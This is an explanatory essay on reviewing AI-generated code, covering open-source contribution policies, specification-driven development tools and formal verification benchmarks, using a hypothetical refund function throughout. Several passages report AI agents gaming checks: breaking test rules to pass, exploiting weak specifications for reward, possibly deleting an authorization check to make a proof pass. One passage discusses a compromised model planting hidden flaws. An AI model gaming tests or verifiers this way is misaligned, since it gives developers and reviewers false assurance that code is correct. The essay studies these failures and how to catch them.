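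Reviewers' accounts of their own habits may not match their behavior. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labeled as the work of a person or of AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with agents and still miss faults in complex code, so their stated caution is weak evidence of how many faults they catch.

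### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects have had to write down their expectations because they accept changes from strangers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hora and Robbes examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

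The Linux kernel, LLVM and QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, have taken different approaches:

| Project | AI-written code | What the submitter must do | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed, but individual maintainers may reject it | Review all of it, certify it personally and take full responsibility | Expected when tools wrote a meaningful part |
| LLVM | Allowed | Read all of it before asking others to, and be able to answer questions | Required when tools wrote a substantial part |
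| QEMU (2025 policy) | Declined | Leave it out | Not applicable |

Every change to the Linux kernel carries a line in which the submitter certifies their right to contribute it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only people to add that line. An AI assistant that finds a nontrivial bug must try to reproduce it, then write and test a fix, but a person must send the fix. The kernel's developers explain that maintainers, the people who decide what enters the project, lose too much time to unverified reports and untested fixes. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also lets maintainers reject a change without detailed review if the submitter can't defend it.

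Linux kernel developers have changed their minds about how to disclose AI use. The rules that came with Linux 7.0 in 2026 called for an "Assisted-by" tag in the permanent record of each change (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). In July, Brauner removed the model's name from the tag, calling it free advertising for software companies (*coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 2026). In October the developers agreed to drop the tag. Maintainers still want the information, but the suggestion was to put it in the cover letter, a message that accompanies a set of changes.

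That would suit maintainers who use disclosure to plan their reviews. In the mailing-list discussion *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, one developer used disclosure to decide how to review a change and how much priority to give it. But LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced them. LLVM still suggests a tag in the commit message as one way to label AI-written work, though it states that the labels are there to help reviewers, not to track generated code.

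LLVM's rules are mainly meant to protect maintainers' time. The project expects each contribution to be worth more than the time spent reviewing it, and calls those that fall short "extractive". It bans agents that act in its repositories without human approval and automated reviewers that post comments no person has checked. It also forbids using AI to fix issues set aside for beginners, because those issues exist to help people learn.

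QEMU's policy, set out in *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, was to decline anything "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The concern was largely legal, since the copyright status of model output was unsettled and contributors could not confidently certify their right to submit it. In May 2026, Bonzini's *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions* proposed loosening the ban, which had been easy to maintain while models' output was rarely usable. The proposal would admit tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes bans on AI coding tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

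All these policies depend heavily on contributors' honesty. A maintainer can't see whether a contributor used AI or read the result. Asking questions helps, but a contributor can paste the questions into a model and send back its answers. The rules probably do more to settle who is responsible for a change and give maintainers grounds for refusing it than to guarantee that anyone has understood it.

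### A fault that the refund tests would miss

Suppose the agent has added a refund button to the staff page and the server function it calls. In its tests, a support worker refunds part of an order and then tries to refund more than the customer paid. The function handles both correctly, and all the tests pass.

But, as mentioned earlier, the function never checks who is calling it, so any logged-in customer can issue refunds. The tests miss this because they all run as a support worker. The agent assumed that only the staff page would call the function, and nothing in its one-line instruction contradicted that.

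A reviewer from the payments team could find the fault by comparing the function with the others behind the staff page. If all the others begin by checking that the caller is on the support staff, the missing check is easy to notice. The reviewer can point the developer to the existing check and ask for a test in which a customer requests a refund and the server refuses.

A reviewer from another team could easily approve the same pull request. GitHub highlights the lines that the agent added or removed, but the problem is a missing line. To notice that, the reviewer has to know already that only support staff may issue refunds, because nobody has written that rule down.

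## Writing the specification before the code

In specification-driven development, the developer and the agent agree on a written specification before the agent starts coding, usually with a plan and a task list, and treat it as the authority on what the software should do. If the specification includes a rule that only support staff may issue refunds, the agent can follow it, and a reviewer from any team can check the code against it.

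Supporters think the most serious errors are those of intent, where the agent writes working code for the wrong thing. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* argues that language models are exceptional at completing patterns, "but not at mind reading". Its example is a request to add photo sharing to an app, which leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some of the guesses will be wrong, and the developer may not notice until deep into the work.

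A misunderstanding also takes less work to fix before the code is written. *Core Concepts at a Glance*, from the open-source tool OpenSpec, compares correcting a one-paragraph proposal with correcting 400 lines of finished code. A page of plain English is quicker to read than a long code change, and the shop's support manager could review it without knowing how to program.

The specification also outlasts the chat where someone requested the work. Podjarny (2025), in *How Tessl's Products Pioneer Spec-Driven Development*, argues that even an agent that understood the code perfectly couldn't tell which parts of the code's behavior it was free to change. For example, if the shop asks an agent to simplify the refund function next year, the agent might remove the key that prevents duplicate refunds unless a written requirement explains the key's purpose.

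Most of the people making these arguments build or sell the tools. The arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements.

### A specification for the refund function

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, defines a specification as a structured, natural-language description of how software should behave, written to guide a coding agent. She distinguishes it from general context files, which apply to all work on a project. For example, "Run the tests before every commit" belongs in a context file, while the rules for refunds belong in a specification.

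The shop's specification might look like the one below. It follows EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, in which each requirement pairs a condition with a response. Amazon's coding tool Kiro uses the same pattern, according to its *Feature Specs*.

> Support staff can refund all or part of what a customer paid for an order.
>
> **Requirements**
>
> 1. When a support worker requests a refund within the limit in requirement 3, the system shall send the money to the card the customer used for the order.
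> 2. When anyone else requests a refund, the system shall refuse it and send nothing to the payment company.
> 3. When a refund would bring the total refunded above what the customer paid, the system shall refuse it.
> 4. When the payment company doesn't confirm a refund, the system shall retry with the same refund key, so that the customer receives the money only once.
> 5. When the system adds or compares amounts, it shall use whole cents.
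>
> **Acceptance criteria**
>
> - A support worker refunds $20 of a $50 order. The card receives $20, and $30 remains refundable.
> - A logged-in customer sends a refund request straight to the server. The server refuses it, and the payment company receives no request.
> - A customer paid $3.30 and has already had $1.10 back. The system allows a refund of $2.20, then refuses a further refund of $0.01.
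> - The connection drops after the payment company sends $20. After the retry, the customer has received $20 in total.

Acceptance criteria are concrete cases that the finished software must handle correctly, and each of these could become a test.

The original instruction was to refund an amount to the customer, which could mean money on the card or store credit. Requirement 1 settles which is meant, and Requirement 2 settles who may call the function. The second criterion adds the missing test, in which a customer makes the request.

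But the specification doesn't define "what the customer paid". Suppose a customer covers a $50 order with a $20 gift voucher and $30 on a card, then returns everything. If the voucher counts as payment, the function sends $50 to a card that was charged only $30. If it doesn't count, the function refunds at most $30, and the customer loses the voucher's value. Code built on either reading passes all four acceptance criteria, because none of them involves a voucher.

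### What the agent drafts and what the person approves

In most of these tools the agent drafts the specification too. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describes three stages, each of which produces a document. Kiro first drafts requirements, including edge cases and error handling, from the developer's request. The developer looks for missing cases, edits the text and confirms it. Kiro then drafts a design that covers components, data and a testing strategy, and the developer checks that it is feasible. Finally, Kiro breaks the design into tasks, which the developer can adjust before starting the agent on them, one at a time or all together.

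An agent that drafts requirements from a one-line request could omit requirement 2 as easily as it omitted the check in the code. The developer would then have to notice a missing sentence instead of a missing line of code. That is probably easier on a single page, but only for someone who knows the rule. Kiro can also analyze its draft for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps.

Kiro also lets a developer who already has an architecture in mind start from the design and derive the requirements from it. For bugs, the first document describes the current behavior, the expected behavior and the behavior that must stay unchanged, according to Kiro's *Specs*. For well-understood features, Kiro suggests Quick Spec, which asks its questions at the start and then writes all three documents without stopping for approval. This saves time but removes the pauses in which a person would catch a wrong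 assumption.

GitHub's Spec Kit is a free toolkit that adds a series of commands to existing agents such as Claude Code. It launched in September 2025 with four phases, and GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* now lists nine steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Records the project's standing principles | Supplies them, for example that the code must validate all user input |
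| Specify | Expands a description into a specification | Describes what to build and why, leaving out the technology |
| Clarify | Asks about anything underspecified and adds the answers | Answers |
| Plan | Writes the technical design | Chooses the technology and architecture |
| Checklist | Writes a list of quality checks for the requirements | Ticks each item that the requirements satisfy |
| Tasks | Breaks the design into ordered tasks | Reviews the list |
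| Analyze | Reports conflicts and gaps between the documents | Has them fixed in the document where they arose |
| Implement | Carries out the tasks, but asks first if any checklist item is unticked | Decides whether to go ahead, then reviews the changes |
| Converge | Compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for any gaps | Runs the last two steps again until no gaps remain |

For smaller features, GitHub suggests skipping the constitution, clarify, checklist and analyze steps. The shop's refund function is small, but skipping the clarify step would remove the agent's best chance to ask about vouchers.

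OpenSpec is less formal. It keeps one folder of specifications that describe how the system behaves now, and another for proposed changes. One command has the agent draft a proposal, the changes to the specification, a design and a task list. After the user reads and adjusts these, a second command has the agent write the code, and a third merges the changes into the main specifications. Because a proposal lists only the requirements that it adds, modifies or removes, the shop could specify refunds without first documenting everything else its software does. OpenSpec's developers call these documents "enablers, not gates", because the user can revise them at any time and doesn't have to formally approve the plan before the agent writes the code. OpenSpec's developers acknowledge that the user is therefore responsible for keeping a change from growing too large.

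In 2025 Tessl, Podjarny's company, began a closed beta of its Framework, which could generate code files directly from specifications. Maple explained in *Tessl launches spec-driven framework and registry to make AI coding agents reliable* that each specification described a component in ordinary language, linked its capabilities to tests and set out its public interface. Later in 2025 Tessl paused the Framework and removed it from its command-line tool, according to the event page for Debois's talk *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams* (2026).

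Tessl's *Spec-Driven Development Tile* describes the company's current offering, a set of written instructions for other companies' agents. Under these instructions, the agent interviews the developer one question at a time, writes the specification and waits for approval. It then writes the code, checks it against the requirements and adds any requirements it discovered along the way. Each specification lists the files it covers and links its requirements to tests. Tessl recommends that a project's automated checks fail when one of those links points to a missing file. This would catch a deleted test file, but not a test that someone had rewritten to check less.

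### How long the specification stays in use

Böckeler sorts the practice into three levels by what happens to the specification after the agent has written the code.

At the lowest level, which she calls spec-first, the developer writes a specification for one task and may then discard it. In October 2025 she placed Kiro at this level. She also placed Spec Kit there because it created a separate branch for each specification, although GitHub described the specifications as "living". Working this way helps developers correct misunderstandings early, but it doesn't provide the long-term memory that Podjarny wants. If the shop later lets warehouse staff issue refunds and changes only the code, requirement 2 becomes false, and an agent that reads it next year might wrongly change the code to match.

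A spec-anchored team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the software's behavior changes. OpenSpec supports this level by merging finished changes into the main specifications. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, has agents reconcile the specifications and the code in both directions. One command compares the specifications with the code and plans the missing work, and another finds functions that exist only in the code and adds them to the specifications. The second command keeps the specifications accurate, but it could also turn a mistake into a requirement. If the code mistakenly let any customer issue refunds, the updated specification would include that, so a person still has to review the update.

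Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, recommends this middle level for most production systems and relies on tests to keep the code consistent with the specification. Tests derived from the specification should fail when the code departs from it, but they can only catch departures in the behavior they cover.

The highest level is spec-as-source, where people edit only the specification and a machine produces all the code. Piskala points out that carmakers already do this for control systems. Their engineers design the systems as diagrams in a program called Simulink, test them by simulation and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. Tessl explored the same idea for general software with its Framework, which marked generated files with a comment against editing them.

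### The claim that the specification is the program

Monperrus (2026) makes the strongest case for that last level in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. He borrows a milestone from compiler writers, who consider a new language mature once its compiler can compile itself.

In Monperrus's experiment, a language model wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, covering its command-line options, error handling and tool-calling loop. He gave Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, the specification and a one-line prompt, and it wrote the agent as a single Python file that needed no editing. He then gave this new agent the same specification and prompt, and it produced another working agent. He verified both programs by hand against the specification.

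In his notation, *s* is the specification and *F* is the process by which an agent implements it:

agent₀ = *F*(*s*, Claude Code)

agent₁ = *F*(*s*, agent₀)

The agent doing the work changes from one line to the next, but *s* stays the same. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the lasting product and the code is disposable, so teams should review the specification instead of the code and rebuild the code when they need it. He advises keeping a specification under 1,500 words and describing inputs, outputs and conditions rather than data structures. To find ambiguities, he suggests giving it to two engineers or two models and comparing how the resulting programs behave. This could expose the voucher problem, but only if someone tested an order paid partly with a voucher.

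The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A compiler contains the rules for translating a program, whereas agent₀ is a short program that sends the specification to a language model, which does most of the translating. The last step therefore shows mainly that a model could implement the same short specification a second time. *F* also isn't a function in the mathematical sense, because a model can write different code each time from the same text, as Böckeler saw when she tried Tessl's Framework. If the shop regenerated its refund function every month, the treatment of vouchers could change even if nobody had edited the specification.

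Monperrus acknowledges that a 926-word specification is a small test and that only recent models pass it. As evidence that the idea extends further, he cites Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM with a specification of about 34,900 words. He also cites a team of three to seven engineers who built a million-line codebase with OpenAI's Codex in five months, without writing any of the code by hand. The team treats its documentation, not the code, as the reference.

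Monperrus also raises a security problem that weakens his own case for skipping code review. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler could insert a hidden flaw into every program it built, including new versions of itself, even though their source code looked clean. A compromised model could do the same to every regenerated version of the refund function, and a reviewer who read only the specification would not see it. He recommends fixing the model version and logging every run, which would help investigators afterward but wouldn't reveal the flaw to a reviewer.

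### Three ways to make the agent comply

A specification has no force of its own. Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, separates the tools by what the agent is able to ignore.

Enforcement by persuasion relies on written instructions, however forceful. Hartman's example is superpowers, a set of prompts that includes a strict rule to write tests first. The model can still break this rule when it has to produce a passing result. Tessl's current instructions also appear to fall into this category.

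Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, place their own method in the same group, even though it looks strict. The user must approve each stage's document before the next stage begins. One agent reviews each document against a fixed list of defects, and another may change only the files named in its task. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent checks for changes not declared in any task, but the same agent also judges the outcome and decides whether to stop. Claude Code enforces the reviewing agent's read-only access, but almost everything else depends on the agents following instructions.

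Hartman's second kind is front-loaded structure, such as Spec Kit. Its staged documents set out the specification and the plan carefully, but little prevents the agent from departing from them once it starts to build. Tests are optional unless the developer asks for them. Even the pause for unticked checklist items relies on the agent, which runs the steps itself.

The third kind consists of controls that the agent cannot edit, which, like a sandbox, work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. In Consort, Hartman's own framework, an ordinary program decides which step comes next, and the work stops at set points until a person approves. The agent can't change the tests during a unit of work, and a task counts as finished only when those tests pass in a separate program that runs them against a temporary copy of a realistic database. If the refund function failed the test in which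 a customer requests a refund, the agent couldn't delete that test or mark the task as finished.

These controls can enforce only what people have put into the tests. For example, Consort would accept either treatment of gift vouchers, because no criterion mentions them. Hartman, who works at the data company Databricks, presents the claim that Consort leads to better code as an untested hypothesis. The differences between tools are also changing. While he was revising the paper, a rival framework called BMAD added its own coordinating program, with checks that run after a batch of work.

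### Older attempts, and what has changed

Developers have tried to work from specifications before, with mixed results. Critics of specification-driven development first compare it to waterfall, in which a team completes and approves its requirements, then its design, and only then its code. Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development*, sees the new practice as a revival of waterfall's heavy documentation and warns that the volume of text files could overwhelm agile development, which proceeds in small steps with frequent feedback.

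Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, says it is a common misconception that specification-driven development is waterfall. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written for Kiro's blog, wants specifications that change along with the software. Atomic Object's *Spec-Driven Development Is Not Waterfall* makes the same distinction, saying that waterfall teams freeze their documents and hand them to someone else, while specification-driven teams keep rewriting theirs as they build. This slightly overstates the contrast, since waterfall teams did revise their plans and agile teams do write specifications. On this account, though, a team can use Kiro either way. If the shop's managers signed off the requirements and refused to reopen them after someone found the voucher problem, they would be practicing waterfall on a small scale. Atlassian, which sells a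 coding agent, accepts that the two methods are alike in benefiting from stopping errors early.

Model-driven development is a closer ancestor of spec-as-source. Its practitioners described software in diagrams or a specialized language, and custom-built generators turned these models into code. Böckeler, who worked on such projects early in her career, recalls that the method never became popular for business software because it added too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove some of that burden because they accept ordinary English and need no custom generator. However, models in the older method had a strict format, so tools could help people keep them valid, complete and consistent, and the generators were predictable. Böckeler worries that the new approach could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models.

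Design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s, attaches conditions to each function. A precondition must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. For the refund function, one precondition is that the caller belongs to the support staff, and one postcondition is that the refundable amount has fallen by exactly the sum refunded. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, can check these conditions while the program runs. Requirement 2 is the same rule as the precondition, but it is written in a text file and has no effect until someone turns it into code or a test.

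Behavior-driven development closes part of that gap. Teams write examples in a "given, when, then" format that customers can read, and tools such as Cucumber run them as tests. The acceptance criteria for refunds could take this form: given a $50 order, when a support worker refunds $20, then $30 remains refundable. Programmers still have to write the code that connects each sentence to the software, though an agent can now write much of it.

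Proponents think agents have made it more worthwhile to write a specification first. Writing code used to take up most of a project's time, and detailed specifications delayed that work and often went out of date before anyone finished them. In an interview with SE Radio (2026), Brooker argued that faster code generation moves the bottleneck to requirements, design, testing and validation. When requirements change, GitHub recommends updating the specification, regenerating the plan and letting the agent do the rest. Agents also draft the documents and can compare them with the code, a task so tedious that many teams used to give up on it.

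Reading hasn't become easier in the same way. When GitHub launched Spec Kit, it asked users how to make the process more enjoyable and acknowledged that "reading walls of text can be tedious". Like approval prompts, the approvals in these tools provide little protection if the developer skims the requirements and clicks "continue".

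## Proving that code meets a formal specification

The shop's refund specification is in English, so a person or a model has to judge whether the code meets it. Formal verification replaces that judgment with a proof. A developer writes the requirements in a formal language, a person or an agent proves that the code meets them, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

The shop's tests try a handful of refunds. A proof about the same function holds for every amount, every order and every history of earlier refunds, including cases that nobody thought to test. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that proof gives a guarantee rather than the confidence that comes from testing. He created Lean, a programming language and a tool for writing and checking proofs.

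Nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof, because a checker verifies it. De Moura wants a core checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, with independent versions as cross-checks. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any step a model makes up and the model has to try again.

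Labor used to be the obstacle to proving code correct. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs so cheap that developers will stop reading generated code, much as they don't read compiler output.

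The physicist Max Tegmark calls the resulting method "vericoding". In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes how a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker. The human's remaining job is the specification, and Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will move there.

### How a verifier checks the refund function

Suppose *P* is what the customer paid for an order, *R* is the total refunded so far and *a* is the amount requested, all in whole cents. *R′* is the total refunded after the function runs. The precondition is *R* ≤ *P*, and the postcondition is *R′* ≤ *P*.

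The agent writes a function that adds *a* to *R* if *a* ≤ *P* − *R*, and otherwise leaves *R* alone. A verifier doesn't run this code. It follows each path through the function and writes down what would have to be true for the postcondition to hold at the end:

- If the request is small enough: whenever *R* ≤ *P* and *a* ≤ *P* − *R*, then *R* + *a* ≤ *P*.
- If the request is too large: whenever *R* ≤ *P* and *a* > *P* − *R*, then *R* ≤ *P*.

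These are called verification conditions, or proof obligations. The verifier passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If the solver shows that there are none, the condition holds for every input. Here the first condition follows from adding *R* to both sides of *a* ≤ *P* − *R*, and the second repeats one of its assumptions.

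Now suppose the agent had compared *a* with *P* instead of *P* − *R*. The function would still refund $20 of a $50 order and refuse to refund $60, so simple tests would pass. But the first condition would assume only that *R* ≤ *P* and *a* ≤ *P*, and the solver could find a counterexample, such as a customer who paid $50, has already had $20 back and requests another $40, bringing the total to $60.

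Loops need more help. Suppose the function calculates *R* by adding up a list of earlier refunds. The verifier doesn't know how long the list is, so it can't follow every possible path. The agent has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. In this case, the invariant is that after *i* passes the running total equals the sum of the first *i* refunds. The verifier then checks three things:

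1. The invariant is true at the start, when the total is zero and the loop has added nothing.
2. If it is true after *i* passes, it is still true after one more.
3. When the loop reaches the end of the list, the invariant implies that the total is *R*.

This is proof by induction. The verifier usually also requires a proof that the loop ends. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models write the code much more easily than these additions.

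### A contract that code can meet by refunding nothing

The postcondition *R′* ≤ *P* requires that the total refunded never exceed the amount paid. A function that refuses every request also meets this condition, so the shop has to add more clauses. Each clause in the table excludes a wrong program that meets all the clauses above it.

| Clause | Wrong program that it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. *R′* ≤ *P* | Refunds $40 and then $20 of a $50 order |
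| 2. If 0 < *a* ≤ *P* − *R*, then *R′* = *R* + *a* | Refunds nothing |
| 3. In every other case, *R′* = *R* | Refunds the remaining $30 when someone asks for $40 |
| 4. If *R′* > *R*, the function sends the payment company at least one request, and each is for *R′* − *R* to the order's card. Otherwise it sends none | Records the refund but sends no money |
| 5. All requests for one refund carry the same key, and no other refund uses it | Retries with a new key after a lost connection, so that the customer receives the money twice |
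| 6. No other order changes | Resets the refund total of a different order |
| 7. Clause 2 applies only if the caller is on the support staff | Refunds any customer who sends a request |

Before the shop added clause 7, clause 2 was wrong as well as incomplete. It required the function to refund anyone who asked, so a correct function that checked the caller would have failed verification. A careful developer would then have noticed the mistake in the contract, but an agent told to make the proof pass might have deleted the check.

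To write the formal contract, the shop must also define *P*, and so decide whether a gift voucher counts as payment, which the English specification left open. But a verifier would accept code written for either definition, including the one that sends the voucher's value to the card.

### How much of the proof is automatic

Dafny, Verus and Lean are three of the main tools for this work, and they divide the labor differently.

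| Tool | Language of the code | Who finds the proof | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Its own | Mostly a solver | Contracts, loop invariants and occasional intermediate steps |
| Verus | Rust | Mostly a solver | The same, plus proof that numbers fit the computer's fixed-size types |
| Lean | Its own | Mostly the agent, with automated help | Theorems about the code, and commands that build their proofs step by step |

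Dafny could prove the two refund conditions without help. In Verus, the agent would also have to show that *R* + *a* fits in the number type that stores it. In Lean, the agent would state the postcondition as a theorem and prove it, although a single automated command could probably handle arithmetic this simple.

Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. De Moura also objects that solvers return a pass or a fail without showing how far the proof got, which gives an agent little information to act on. He adds that solver proofs can break when the solver changes or when a developer rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. De Moura has a stake in Lean, but he also created Z3, a widely used solver, so he knows both methods.

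The difference is shrinking. Slides from Lean (2026), the nonprofit project that develops the language, describe a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean. In preliminary results, it ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

### The 2025 benchmark and what followed

Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 formal specifications in September 2025: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They tested nine models on the specifications that passed quality checks. Each model had to write both the code and the proof. It usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages between them.

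| Tool | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the first column, but a developer with one model would have got the results in the second. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the gaps aren't due only to the tools. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean did worst largely because models had learned it from mathematics rather than from programs.

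Some of the proofs were valid but proved something other than what the task's author had meant, because the specifications were flawed. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

The same study also tested models on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 tasks in which the code and specification already exist and the model only has to complete the proof. The best model in June 2024 solved 68% of the tasks. In the new tests, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%, and all the models together solved 96%.

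Agents that keep revising their proofs have since improved sharply in Lean. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 solved 14.3% of VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, and the nine models together solved about 25%. By November 2026, according to *Eureka* (2026), four agent systems that use Lean's feedback had each proved at least 84.7% of VERINA, and one, Aleph Prover, had proved all of it. General-purpose models without such a system proved 10.6% to 19.6%, even with 128 attempts per task. The setups differed, and some systems received the code and had to write only the proof, so these figures exaggerate the progress somewhat.

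Much of the gain probably comes from the feedback loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran part of the 2025 Lean benchmark on newer models with reasoning turned off, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, solved only 24.6%. The agent doesn't need to be built specially for proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole theorems to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and reports better results than earlier systems that were.

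These tasks mostly involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove it correct. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8 projects, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

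The unproved 12.7% matters more than its size suggests, because it may include specifications that the agent couldn't prove because its code violates them. The hardest specifications tended to depend on long chains of supporting results that the agent had to work out itself. Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent completed more proofs by replacing a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one. The new code was correct, and the specifications did not require it to be fast.

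### Verified software that agents have written

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports the largest result so far. Claude Code agents verified the existing 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days, including the time to build the framework for it. One of the theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors.

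This theorem differs from seL4's, so 102 days and 20 person-years are only loosely comparable, but the difference is still large for a two-person team. The work uncovered 10 bugs in the kernel and one in a bundled search program, including several that could crash the system. When the researchers changed the kernel's code, an agent could repair all the proofs within several hours. Upkeep used to be a major part of the work on verified software.

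The agents needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents good at proving a clearly stated claim but poor at choosing the concepts in which to state it. Left alone, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software in the SPARK programming language, almost all written by agents. The software includes encryption, secure web connections and a messaging program. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions, but for most of the software these proofs show only that the program won't fail while running, for instance by reading outside its memory. Only a few parts, such as the AES encryption code, are proved to compute the right answer. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to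 40 times less effort than verification by hand, based on a single comparison between six hours of supervision and about six weeks of a junior developer's work.

Agents also rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, as a verified Lean library called lean-zip. This took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns the original.

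### Wrong and weak specifications

The lean-zip theorem has the same weakness as the first refund clause. On its own, it doesn't show that the library compresses data, because it would also be true of a library that returned its input unchanged. The developers had other evidence, since the code passed zlib's existing tests and they proved further properties.

Philipp found faults of this kind in finished, verified code. In the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, the agent wrote a step that was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. The proofs passed because they covered only runtime errors. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely, the agent swapped two inputs when it calculated the encryption keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The opening exchange with another computer worked, but the first encrypted message failed.

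Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly announced an empty result. Their theorem about surviving a crash assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover the user's saved files. An agent had noted this in a long project document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of the problem when they asked whether all the work was finished.

Training can make models more likely to exploit weak specifications, which a program can satisfy without doing what was intended. Tan rewarded a model for producing Dafny programs that passed verification, and its average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the apparent progress came from such exploits. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its work, the pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

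Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is still far easier than writing a proof. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the agent prove that a faster one gives the same results. This works well for compression or sorting but would help less with refunds, where the simple program could also handle vouchers wrongly.

De Moura also argues that trying to prove that code meets a specification exposes wrong assumptions. This is true when the specification requires too much, as clause 2 did before the shop restricted it to support staff. But when a specification requires too little, the proof is easier, so attempting it doesn't reveal the mistake.

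### Ways to test a specification

The shop could test its contract before anyone writes the code. One of its acceptance criteria is that when a support worker refunds $20 of a $50 order, the card receives $20. Clause 1 allows that outcome, but it also allows the card to receive nothing, so the contract is too weak. A developer can discover this kind of weakness with a few examples.

Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was faulty, either because no program could meet it or because it contradicted another specification. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show that a specification matches what people wanted.

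Ordinary tests can reveal that kind of gap after verification. *AxDafny* (2026) describes translating verified Dafny programs into Python and running them on the original tests for each problem. If a verified program fails, its specification probably left something out. Philipp caught the FrodoKEM fault with published test values, and the SSH fault by connecting to OpenSSH, an independently written program. An agent's own tests might have missed both faults, because they could repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

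Large projects can also reduce how much specification people have to read. The proof about xv6 contains hundreds of intermediate specifications, but a mistake in one of them can't make the final theorem false. Apart from the model of the processor and the program files, a reader has to check only a few thousand lines of definitions. The theorem would still be true of a system that printed nothing, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran xv6 to confirm that it produced output.

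### Bugs beside the verified code

A proof covers only the code it is about. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. Over 105 million runs, a Claude agent found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a small malformed file could crash lean-zip's code for opening archives, which had no proofs.

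Both bugs were real, but the result mostly favors verification. Programs that decompress files have a long history of memory errors, but here an agent looking for them found none in the code it was attacking. Similarly, a 2011 study found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler.

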